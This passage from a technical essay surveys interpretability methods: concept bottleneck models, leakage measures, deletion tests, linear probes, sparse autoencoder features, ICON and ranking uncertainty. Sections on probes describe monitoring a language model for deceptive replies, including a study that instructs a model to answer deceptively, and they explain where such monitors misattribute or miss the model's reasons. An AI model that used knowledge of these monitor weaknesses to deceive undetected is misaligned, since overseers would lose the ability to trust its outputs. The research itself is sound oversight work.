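Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the answer from leakage about other concepts. Their score for the first kind uses mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If cᵢ is the true value of a concept, xᵢ its activation in the model, y the correct answer and H(y) the total uncertainty about the answer, then

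leakageᵢ = max(0, [I(xᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

The score is positive if the activation contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. The score for the second kind is positive if the activations for two concepts share more information than the true concepts do. For instance, the "time pressure" activation might contain information about "payment request" beyond the ordinary correlation between the two concepts.

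These scores detect differences that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of coloured shapes, and both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the final answer. The second model was trained with a tenth as much weight on the concept labels as the first. The researchers then replaced every activation with the true value of its concept. The first model did as well as a final layer trained on true values, while the second fell 67 percentage points short. Its final layer had learned to use information that the true concepts don't contain.

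Across eight datasets, the score for leakage about the answer correlated with this kind of shortfall at between 0.49 and 0.84. The lowest figure came from photographs of skin lesions, so the score is a useful warning sign but an imperfect substitute for the replacement test. That test can also miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues regard a bad result as proof of leakage, but they do not think a good result rules it out.

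Steerling-8B should leak less than a model with only named concepts, because its unknown part and residual can carry whatever the names omit. To stay accurate, a model has to carry information outside its concept list somewhere, and a separate entry labelled "residual" misleads an overseer less than the same information hidden under the label "sports".

During the main run, the developers also protected the known concepts by often sending the output layer the correct labels instead of the model's own activations. They did this all the time at first and half the time by the end. In a small-scale comparison, reducing the share to zero lowered the match between vectors and names from about 3.7 to 2.6. In the second stage, they phased out the correct labels, since nobody supplies them when the model is in use. The match didn't collapse this time, but the language loss could again push extra information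 into the activations, which is how Madsen and colleagues explain leakage.

The independence loss doesn't test whether "sports" carries gender, because it compares the known part as a whole with the unknown part as a whole and detects only linear relationships. It also nearly doubled in the final stage, from 1.5 to 2.9, which means the two parts overlapped more. To check "sports" for gender, an overseer would have to compare the activations directly on passages with the same sports content and different genders.

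### Tests that delete or correct concepts

The usual intervention test on a concept model replaces wrong activations with correct ones and checks whether the final answers improve. Almudévar and colleagues found that ordinary concept models can make more errors after researchers correct many concepts, and they attribute this to leakage. Researchers must also choose the replacement values. When the final layer uses activations before their conversion to probabilities, complete certainty that a concept is present or absent corresponds to plus or minus infinity, so researchers usually substitute the 95th or 5th percentile of the activations in the data. Almudévar and colleagues object that these percentiles can differ markedly from the activations that images with or without the concept produce.

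Another test deletes a concept and compares the change in the output with the change that the concept's contribution predicts. For a fixed linear layer, the two always match, so the test is informative only if something after the concepts is non-linear. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, an image classifier that rebuilds an internal layer from learned concepts and passes only the rebuilt version onwards. This leaves no residual, and the contributions still add up to the logit.

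However, the contributions in FaCT use weights that depend on the image. Its layers multiply an ordinary weighted sum by a measure of how closely the inputs line up with the weights. Take a single unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and activations of 3 and 4, where this measure is the cosine between the two. The weighted sum is 5, the cosine is 1, and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. If we delete the second activation, the weighted sum falls to 1.8 and the cosine falls to 0.6, so the output is 1.08. The output has dropped by 3.92, although the deleted activation's contribution was only 3.2. Contributions that sum exactly to the output, with no residual, can therefore misstate the effect of a deletion. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that their contributions outperform existing approximate measures of a concept's importance, which is a reason to prefer them but doesn't make them exact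 predictions of what a deletion would do.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue against deletion tests altogether. They study explanations that researchers add to an image model after it has been trained. They list very different ways of deleting a concept, including painting part of the image grey, filling it with plausible background and setting an activation to zero. It is unclear whether any of these removes the whole concept and nothing else. Deletion may also put the network in a state that never normally occurs, a problem it shares with interventional Shapley values.

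Their alternative measure uses the unmodified input. It combines the concepts and importance scores in a simple linear formula, as a reader of the explanation would have to, and compares the result with the model's outputs for all classes. To test it, they made explanations increasingly random, which should lower the score on any sensible measure of faithfulness. Of the measures they compared, only their own passed this test. It rated many visually compelling explanations as unfaithful.

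Kumar and Ahuja think that models with built-in explanations don't need such a test. Steerling-8B is a reason to doubt this, because random concepts would get a perfect score if the residual were included in the sum. A fair test would leave the residual out, compare the remaining sum with the model's logits for all tokens, and repeat the comparison with random vectors. The developers could run it on the finished model with little compute. Even a good result would support the concepts as a whole, not the name given to any particular concept.

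Contributions also predict only the immediate change in a logit. Steerling-8B reveals its tokens one at a time, so a different choice at one position alters the hidden states at others, and the finished text may change in ways that no single list of contributions would predict. Even at the first step, removing the publishing concept raises the logit of every token it had been lowering, and Madsen and colleagues found that unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. When a user asks to suppress a concept, their software therefore removes only the concept's positive contributions.

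### Changing the activation or changing the input

All these interventions take place inside the model, but a person who wants a different decision usually has to change the input. In the flagged email, lowering the activation of "payment request" from 0.5 to 0 reduces the score from 1.1 to −0.4, and the message goes through. If the sender instead deletes the sentence that asks for money but still mentions an unpaid invoice, the activation might fall only to 0.2. The score would then be 0.2, and the screener would still stop the message. If the deleted sentence also contained the deadline, "time pressure" would fall as well, and the score might drop below zero. The result depends on the network that computes these activations from the email.

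Steerling-8B has a separate method for questions about the input. It scores each word in the prompt with integrated gradients, the method from the brain-scan tests, but starts from a masked token instead of a blank image. The mask is a good reference value because masked tokens appeared throughout the model's training, whereas many other explanation methods use blanks that were not in the training data.

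However, these word scores measure each word's effect on the output logit, not on any concept. A user sees a list of influential words and a list of influential concepts, but not which words activated which concept. To find out why "publishing" was active, an overseer could mask the words one by one and watch how the concept's activation changes. FaCT links the input to concepts directly by dividing each concept's activation into contributions from individual pixels. In one example, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus", and the user can see where the yellow is in the picture. The weights again depend on the image, so repainting the bus could change the logit by more or less than 4.3%.

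## Linear probes: explaining the alarm or explaining the model

The contributions in the email screener add up to the score that decides whether a message goes through. A linear probe's contributions also add up to a score, but the model being examined never computes that score. Suppose the company uses a language model to answer its mail, and a monitoring team attaches a probe for deceptive replies to one of the model's layers. The probe can raise an alarm, but removing it would not change the model's replies.

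An overseer might want to know why the alarm went off or why the model wrote the reply. The probe's contributions give an exact answer only to the first question. That answer is useful, for instance, when a harmless reply sets off the alarm and the team wants to fix the probe. But the explanation depends on whether the team chooses to divide the score among the layer's units, the words of the text or a set of learned features.

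### Dividing the score among units

Take a layer with only two units. We can describe the same activations in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, as long as we rotate the probe's weights too:

| Coordinates | Activations | Weights | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

One unit has all the credit in the first row and half of it in the second. If the original activations were (1, 1), the same rotation would move the whole contribution from the first unit to the second. Centring doesn't help, because a rotation mixes the variables.

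Nobody would rotate the email screener, since a blend of "time pressure" and "payment request" has no name. The units in a layer of a language model usually have no names to lose. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the algebra for two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂. If we rotate the output of the first layer by O, the second layer can undo it:

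W₂O⁻¹ × OW₁x = W₂W₁x

The rotated network computes the same function, but its units have different activations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states a similar result for an idealised version of the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer of a transformer adds to. (This is unrelated to the residual in a concept model.) A ridge penalty doesn't distinguish between the versions either, because it depends only on the length of the weight vector. A ridge probe trained on rotated activations therefore gives the same scores, provided that nobody standardises the units first.

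Some parts of a network do have special coordinates. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an activation function that acts on each unit separately makes features more likely to line up with individual units, though they often don't. The residual stream has no such function, but *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that special coordinates emerge there too in practice. It attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of coordinates.

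In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of coordinates matters. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models, matched each unit of one model with the most similar unit of another, and checked the match on sentences they hadn't used for matching. The average correlation was 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates gave the higher correlation in every pair of models, but a rotation chosen to maximise the match gave a higher one still. This is good evidence that units aren't completely arbitrary, but a difference of 0.02 is a poor reason to treat a ranked list of unit numbers as the reasons for an alarm.

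### Dividing it among words

A probe can also compute a score at every token, and the alarm then depends on how the software combines those scores. Suppose a four-token reply has scores of 0.2, 3.0, −0.4 and 0.4. If the alarm uses the average, the second token contributes 0.75 of the 0.8 total. If it uses the highest score, the total is attributed entirely to the second token. If it uses only the last token's score, the total is attributed entirely to that token, even though the model has already carried information from earlier tokens into its activations there.

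Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that the token scores themselves are noisy. They used a collection of photographs with labelled surfaces, in which each token represents a patch of the image. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches showing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. For a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the heat maps for "person" and "animal" highlighted the same area.

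The reliable evidence was in a few extreme tokens. On everyday photographs, detection based on those tokens had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over tokens and 0.36 for the last token. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. On short texts labelled with emotions, the corresponding scores were 0.45, 0.28 and 0.21. Readers of a heat map should therefore give little weight to moderately coloured words, even when they cover most of the text.

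### Dividing it among learned features

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to get parts that people can name. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few items in a large dictionary of directions, called features. If h is the list of activations, dᵢ the direction of feature i and fᵢ its activation, then the probe's score without the bias is

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

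Each term is again an activation times a fixed weight, but the terms depend on which dictionary is chosen. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the probe's weights are (1, 1), so the score is 3. One dictionary has a feature "threat" with direction (1, 0) and a feature "deadline" with direction (0, 1), which contribute 2 and 1. Another has a single feature, "threat with a deadline", with direction (2, 1), which contributes 3. Both dictionaries reconstruct h exactly.

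Real dictionaries don't rebuild activations exactly. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this method to a probe that detects whether a factual statement is true, using a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The rebuilt activations missed about a fifth of the original's squared size, and whatever the probe picks up in that missing part can't be matched to a named feature.

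The split also depends on how the builders fitted the probe. Tiwari and colleagues tried a logistic probe with several penalties on large weights. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the features with the largest weights changed. Of the top 30 without a penalty, only about 23 stayed in the top 30 under a light penalty, 18 under a stronger one and 4 under the strongest. The cause is again collinearity, because the layer has thousands of correlated activations. The researchers switched to a probe with no penalty to set, which makes the list reproducible, but other lists could still be reasonable.

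### Decodable but unused

A property is decodable if a probe can detect it in the activations. The model uses the property if changing it inside the model changes the output. Suppose one activation tracks the length of an email and every later layer gives that activation a weight of zero. A probe for length would be perfectly accurate, and its contributions would be correct, but no reply would depend on length.

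Networks often carry unused information, because it arrives with the input and there is little training pressure to remove it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models on versions of a task that did or didn't require a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb. Probes detected the property about equally well in both cases, even when the models learned their word representations from scratch, so the information wasn't just left over from earlier training.

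Newer work finds the same gap in several forms. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process nested brackets. Probes could detect how deeply a bracket was nested, but deleting the directions they used had almost no effect on behaviour. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was equally accurate at every layer of Chameleon-7B, but interventions worked best at layer 5, so the probe's accuracy did not indicate where to intervene. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that all four models studied encoded a word's broader category, but one, Qwen3 14B, often responded only weakly when researchers changed that information.

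Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores calculated only from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, including probe weights and correlations, generally can't determine what an intervention will do. If two activations are equal on every prompt, like those of the two urgency concepts in the screener, we can't learn what happens when we delete only one of them, however much of this data we collect.

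Guo and colleagues then deleted single features in language models and compared the results with two predictions. When a deletion had an effect, a probe's weights predicted its direction correctly in 17–35% of cases. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's own output is to each activation, did so in 91–97%. These probes use only the last token, so they predict no change when a feature is active only earlier in the text. Such a prediction is wrong whenever the deletion has an effect, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that probes usually predict the wrong direction. The failure still matters to someone who uses a probe's list to choose which feature to delete.

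Tiwari and colleagues ran a similar test on their truth probe, after instructing the model to answer deceptively. They deleted 16 features at a time and counted how often the model switched between "True" and "False":

| Features deleted | Answers that switched | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by weight and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both the probe's weights and the model's sensitivity | 12.1% | 0.05 |
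| Largest probe weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest model sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ranking features by the probe's weights and by the model's sensitivity gave quite different results, with only 12 features in common among the top 100. But deleting the probe's whole direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the model does use something in that direction. Contributions did much better than raw weights at finding the features involved.

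The poor result for sensitivity seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found gradients very accurate, but the two studies used gradients differently. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the size of the gradient alone, and a feature with a large gradient may hardly ever be active. Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the change that the deletion makes, which depends on how active the feature is. In both studies, a weight or gradient alone was a poor guide, and the better method included the activation. To explain the model's answer, an overseer can therefore use a score that combines a weight with the activation, as a contribution does, but the weight has to come from the model's output, not the probe.

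Even features that influence the answer may not do what the probe's name suggests. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the features that ranked high on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing these features pushed the model towards "False" without making it more honest.

### Separate circuits for the alarm and the output

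Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared the two explanations directly. For each prompt, they traced which learned features, across all the earlier layers, produced a probe's score. They then traced which features produced the model's next token, and sorted the results into features found only in the probe's circuit, only in the output's circuit, or in both. Finally they deleted each group. The table gives the probe's score after each deletion in Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, how often the next token changed:

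| Probe | Nothing deleted | Probe-only features deleted | Output-only features deleted | Shared features deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, more than half of the probe's score depended on features whose removal never changed the next token. In the paper's example of how this can happen, a prompt quotes abuse from a harassment report, and the model continues with the harmless word "removed". The activations represent the abuse, so the toxicity probe gives a high score, but explaining that score would not explain why the model chose "removed".

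Palit and colleagues conclude that the two circuits do not overlap causally, which is too strong. Roughly half of the features in each probe's circuit were also in the output's circuit. For every probe except sentiment, deleting these shared features changed the score more than deleting the probe-only ones. The truthfulness probe had the most overlap, which fits the finding of Tiwari and colleagues that a truth probe's direction affects the answer. The test also checks only whether the most likely next token changes, so it would miss changes in that token's probability or later in the text. Palit and colleagues did not compare their results with deleting randomly chosen features, which would show how easily the next token changes when several hundred features are deleted at once.

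The probe's circuit still helps explain the probe. One of the strongest features behind the truthfulness score responds to city and country names, probably because the training examples included statements such as "The capital of Japan is Osaka". A frequent feature in the sentiment circuit was about equally active for good and bad film reviews. A monitoring team would want to know about such features before trusting the alarms on other kinds of text.

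### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is meant to connect a probe to the model's output. Researchers train a probe for a concept, such as "ruler in the picture", and take its weights as a direction. They then calculate whether a small step in that direction raises the model's logit for, say, melanoma. The usual score, TCAV, is the share of images for which the step raises the logit. A share of 50% means the direction has no consistent effect.

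A linear attribution score can wrongly credit a concept that the model doesn't use, because the concept's direction may also represent other concepts. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction, so if the model responds to beards, neckties get a high score too. Some researchers replace the probe's weights with the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which avoids the suppressor problem but not this one.

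### The ICON study

Rane and colleagues tested probes, concept activation vectors and the statisticians' measures on models for which they knew the right result, and proposed their own method, ICON. Whereas a probe predicts a concept from a layer's activations, ICON predicts the activations from all the concepts together, along with the correct answer to the model's task, and calculates what share of the layer's variance each one explains.

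The method works in two steps. The first, partial least squares, finds a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what these combinations account for, looks for the next pair, and continues until a new pair adds little. The second step divides the variance that the concepts explain in each combination of activations. It adds the concepts one at a time, starting with the one with the largest squared weight, and credits each with the additional variance it explains. The shares and an unexplained remainder sum to 100% at every layer.

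For the main test, the researchers generated 100 concepts and small images of coloured shapes. Only 15 concepts influenced the images. Another 60 had no influence, but each had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of those 15. The researchers trained 90 networks on a yes-or-no task and calculated each concept's true importance at each layer, as the share of the layer's variance that comes from setting the concept to different values. They then gave every method 30 concepts and 500 images.

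ICON competed against seven methods: marginal R² (each concept alone), partial R² (the loss when a concept is dropped, which is Darlington's usefulness), Shapley R², standardised coefficients, linear probes and two kinds of concept activation vector. After rescaling each method's scores to sum to 1, the researchers measured the error as

error = ½ Σ |true share − estimated share|

where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement.

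| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Most of the other methods' error in the two hidden layers came from concepts that were merely correlated with an influential one and from two concepts that affected both the image and the answer. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the credit given to concepts without influence grew by a factor of 8 to 16 for marginal R² and 8 to 12 for linear probes, but by at most 1.2 for ICON. Partial R² and standardised coefficients didn't get worse with correlation, but even without it they gave these concepts three to seven times as much credit as ICON did.

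As Rane and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and concept activation vectors, whose scores were never meant to be shares of variance. It is fair to the R² measures. For an overseer who wants to explain a decision, the last row of the table, which covers the model's output, matters most. There is only one number to explain there, so ordinary regression works well, and partial R² did slightly better than ICON. ICON's advantage is in hidden layers and small samples. In the layer before the output, it needed about 250 images to match the accuracy that partial R² reached with about 5,000.

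### A clean model wrongly flagged

The second experiment used photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues trained one network on images without the microscope artefact (the visible edge of the lens) and nine others after inserting it into 10% to 90% of the melanoma images. The share ICON attributed to the artefact at the output rose from about 0% in the clean model to 43% in the most affected one. These are shares of the explained variance only, and in the clean model about 55% of the variance at the output remained unexplained.

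They then audited the clean model with test images in which the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma, up to 0.94. Although the model had never seen the artefact in training, the linear probe's share for it rose to as much as 12%, and both kinds of concept activation vector gave it high and erratic scores. ICON stayed below 1%. The probe's share rose because the network represents melanoma, and if nearly every melanoma image has the artefact, a probe can predict the artefact from the melanoma. An auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model used the artefact as a shortcut, because of a correlation that was only in the test images.

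The same mistake can occur with real data. In a model that estimates people's age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status second, after age itself. Retired people are older, so any representation of age also contains some information about employment. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. A separate statistical test found that the prediction depended on three concepts beyond age, the same three that ICON ranked next, but found no significant dependence on employment status.

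ICON did flag a shortcut in a model that identifies binge drinkers from brain scans. It attributed the model's output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which men and women were equally likely to be binge drinkers, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Who should get the shared variance?

ICON's low rate of false alarms depends on its rule that the strongest concept is credited with all the variance it shares with weaker ones. Statisticians have long objected to adding variables in a fixed order because the shares can depend heavily on that order, as they did in Grömping's Swiss data. ICON chooses the order by a stated rule, but this doesn't make the shares less sensitive to the order. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a convention, adopted because the data can't determine which concept the shared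 variance belongs to.

Suppose a score is 1.0x₁ + 0.9x₂, both concepts have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula uses both concepts almost equally, but ICON adds x₁ first and gives it 91% of the variance, which leaves 9% for x₂. If retraining swaps the two weights, the shares swap as well. With the original weights, averaging over orderings gives x₁ 51% and x₂ 49%, and partial R² gives them 11% and 9%.

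The experiment with coloured shapes couldn't reveal this weakness. The 15 influential concepts were independent of one another, so whenever two concepts were correlated, at least one of them had no influence on the model. Giving all the credit to the stronger concept is then usually right. In the skin-lesion experiment, the researchers measured how well ICON detects a real shortcut only on images where the artefact had a correlation of 0.30 with melanoma. At 0.94, ICON might have given most of the artefact's share to the diagnosis, since it can also assign credit to the correct answer.

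The rule suits a researcher who has 30 candidate concepts and can follow up only a few. It suits an auditor looking for a forbidden factor much less well, because missing that factor is worse than checking an innocent one. If x₂ were nationality, its 9% share would look minor, even though the two concepts' squared weights in ICON's first step would be nearly equal (51% and 49%). An auditor can ask for those weights alongside the shares, and should treat a small share as reassuring only if no stronger concept in the same combination is correlated with the forbidden one.

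## How firm a ranking is and what a short list hides

The list for the flagged email ranks "time pressure" (1.8) above "payment request" (1.5), and it includes every concept the screener has. For a model with thousands of concepts, the list usually shows only the top five or ten. An overseer reading a short list needs to know how easily the order could have been different and whether the missing entries would change their understanding of the decision.

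For one decision by one linear layer, the order is certain because both numbers are exact. Uncertainty arises when people use the ranking for something broader, or when the model is too complicated for an exact calculation. It has several sources, and an interval around a score means little until someone says which source it covers:

| What varies | Where it matters | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
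| The approximation | SHAP scores that software estimates from random samples | More computing time |
| The emails in the audit | Average contributions over a year of mail | More emails |
| The assumed typical email | Centred contributions and SHAP scores | Agreement on a reference group |
| The training data | Any claim about what the next version will show | More training emails in which the concepts occur separately |

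### Comparing two bars

Suppose that refitting the final layer on new samples of mail gives each of the two contributions a standard error of 0.3. An interval of two standard errors either way runs from 1.2 to 2.4 for "time pressure" and from 0.9 to 2.1 for "payment request". The intervals overlap a great deal, but that doesn't settle whether the order is firm, which depends on the standard error of the difference:

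SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and 0.3 is the true gap, we get:

| Correlation of errors | SE of the difference | Gap in standard errors | Refits that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.19 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 24% |
| −0.8 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 30% |

The two bars and their intervals look the same in all three rows. At a correlation of +0.95 the gap would be more than three standard errors, so the order would be quite firm even though the intervals overlap. Near-duplicate concepts usually have negatively correlated errors, because one gains the weight that the other loses, so their order is especially unreliable.

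Intervals that don't overlap are more informative. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.3 and their intervals don't overlap, the scores differ by more than 1.2. The standard error of that difference is at most 0.6, whatever the correlation, so the difference is more than two standard errors.

### Intervals for ranks

Statisticians encountered this problem in league tables. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) warns that students may choose a school based on noise, and that resources may go to a hospital whose top rank is unstable. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) took a method for ranking institutions and adapted it to feature importance.

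They start from a table with one row per case and one column per feature, for example the absolute SHAP values for each of 1,000 predictions. A feature's importance is its column average. For each pair of features, they subtract one column from the other and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is clearly above or below zero. Using differences accounts for the correlation between the two columns.

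With 20 features there are 380 such tests, counting each direction separately. If all 20 features were equally important, running every test at the 5% level would produce about 19 false results. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore use stricter thresholds. In Holm's procedure, the smallest p-value must be below 5% divided by 380, the next below 5% divided by 379, and so on until one fails.

The rank intervals then come from counting. If rank 1 is the most important of p features,

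best possible rank = 1 + number of features clearly above it

worst possible rank = p − number of features clearly below it

Suppose an auditor tests four concepts this way. "Payment request" is clearly above "time pressure" and "month end", "known sender" is clearly above "month end", and the other comparisons are inconclusive:

| Concept | Clearly above it | Clearly below it | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
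| Payment request | 0 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Known sender | 0 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Time pressure | 1 | 0 | 2–4 |
| Month end | 2 | 0 | 3–4 |

Three concepts could belong to the top two, so an auditor who wants to be sure of including both has to examine all three. The procedure guarantees at least a 95% probability that all the intervals are right at once. The guarantee has to be joint because people look at the ranking before they pick out the winners, but it also makes the intervals wide. In most of the researchers' simulations, the intervals were right almost 100% of the time when the target was only 90%.

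On real data, the researchers trained a model to predict bicycle rentals and explained it with samples of 50 cases. Two rankings, which differed in the positions of "working day" and "month", appeared in 69.4% and 29.1% of samples, although the model never changed. The rank intervals for 50 cases showed this uncertainty, and a sample of 1,000 gave a more stable ranking. In another dataset, 31 of 118 features had an importance of exactly zero, so each could have any of the bottom 31 ranks.

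Neuhof and Benjamini also applied the method to retraining. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on different samples of 3,000 criminal defendants. The forests were about equally accurate, but the ranking was still uncertain with ten of them.

Such intervals are easy to misread because they describe average importance over all the models that training could produce. Suppose "time pressure" outranks "payment request" in 60% of retrained screeners and is also slightly higher on average. With enough retraining runs, the method would rank "time pressure" first with high confidence, even though 40% of retrained screeners would have the opposite order. An auditor who wants to know whether next month's screener will show the same list should count how often the order changes between retraining runs.

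### Testing only the top places

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, mainly study approximation errors. An exact SHAP calculation has to consider every subset of the features, so software often samples subsets at random instead. A second run on the same case can therefore rank the features differently.

Their test compares the highest score with every lower one. If it clearly beats them all, the test moves on to the second place, and it stops at the first place it can't confirm. Because the test takes into account that the top feature was picked for having the highest score, it needs no correction for the number of pairs. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test reduces to a familiar one:

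(score₁ − score₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²) > 1.96

For scores of 1.8 and 1.5 with standard errors of 0.3, the left side is only 0.7. The software would need nearly eight times as many random samples to confirm the order. Repeating the test as samples are added, until it succeeds, makes a false confirmation more likely, so Goldwasser and Hooker also provide versions that correct for repeated testing.

They tried the test on neural networks and five datasets, explaining 30 cases from each and repeating each explanation 50 times. The error rate stayed within the chosen limit. On a German dataset of loan applicants, the test usually confirmed more places in the ranking than Neuhof and Benjamini's method. But for more than a quarter of the applicants, it couldn't confirm even the top feature at the 5% level. A lender who gave that feature as the main reason for refusing one of these applicants might have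 named a different one after running the software again.

More computing time removes this problem, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about which inputs count as typical.

Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, calculate how SHAP scores change under different assumptions about the population. In one of their examples, a feature scores 0.25 and ranks first if 75% of the population has it. For the same model and the same case, it scores 0.08 and ranks last if only 25% of the population has it. On a real dataset, most rankings depended on the assumptions, even when the researchers looked only at the top three features.

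They propose checking whether one feature "dominates" another, meaning it scores at least as high under every assumption in the range. This is easy to check for centred contributions. If the average of "time pressure" is anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, its centred contribution to the flagged email is at most 0.8. If the average of "payment request" is between 0.05 and 0.15, its centred contribution is at least 1.05, so "payment request" dominates.

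### Small contributions that outweigh the list

Even a firm ranking can mislead if readers see only the top of it. Suppose a model has 510 concepts and no bias term. The ten largest contributions add up to +4, and the other 500 are −0.01 each, or −5 in total. The score is −1, but a top-ten list shows only contributions that raise the score. Each omitted contribution is a fortieth the size of the average listed one, so omitting any one of them would make little difference.

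In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) tested how much the smaller terms matter in concept bottleneck models that classify birds. When they kept the five largest weights for each species and set the rest to zero, 49%, 81% and 98% of predictions changed in three existing models. The 49% figure is for the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, which already has a sparse final layer.

The researchers selected weights rather than the largest contributions to each image, so the test differs slightly from shortening a list. Keeping the largest contributions would probably have preserved more of the predictions. Still, these rates are far too high for anyone to assume that five concepts explain a decision.

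### Making the short list complete

Srivastava and colleagues' solution is to train the model so that there is little left to hide. They define the number of effective concepts, or NEC, as the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = number of non-zero weights / number of classes

To reach an NEC of 5, they adjust a lasso-like penalty until about five weights per class remain, then remove the smallest if there are still too many. In their own model, keeping only the top five weights then changed just 0.12% of predictions. A small change was almost guaranteed, because there were almost no other weights to remove.

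Many sparse models still use well over five concepts per class. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports about 25 to 34 effective concepts per class for several methods on five image collections, so a top-five list would leave out most of the concepts.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that an NEC of 5 limits a three-class model to at most 15 concepts altogether, even if different images of the same class call for different ones. They instead count the contributing concepts for each decision, taking the smallest number of contributions whose absolute values make up at least 95% of the total, and average this count over images and classes. This measure exposes the problem in the example with 510 concepts, where the absolute values total 9 and it takes 465 contributions to reach 95%.

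Their model takes its concepts from an existing image classifier and has a language model name them. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original classifier and of an older label-free model:

| Images | Original classifier | New model, 5 contributing concepts | New model, average for 5 to 30 | Label-free model, 5 contributing concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 58.1% |
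| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 62.2% |

Using a list of about five concepts now lowers accuracy by three to seven points, far less than with the older method. The loss still depends heavily on the design. With a strict limit of ten active concepts, the model in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gets 34.6% on ImageNet, more than double its baseline.

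Some models let the length of the list vary. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) puts a model's concepts in a fixed order and, during training, repeatedly switches off all those after a random point, so that the model learns to answer from any number of them. In use, the model adds concepts one by one and stops when it is confident enough. It recognised a gorilla with 90% confidence from two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. The concepts it didn't add had no influence on the answer, so a list of the ones it used is complete.

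Skin lesions were again the hardest case. The model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy on them, but 27 or fewer on three of the easier collections. Stammer and colleagues partly blame the weak classifier that guided their choice of concepts. Even so, doctors may have to choose between a short explanation and a more accurate diagnosis.

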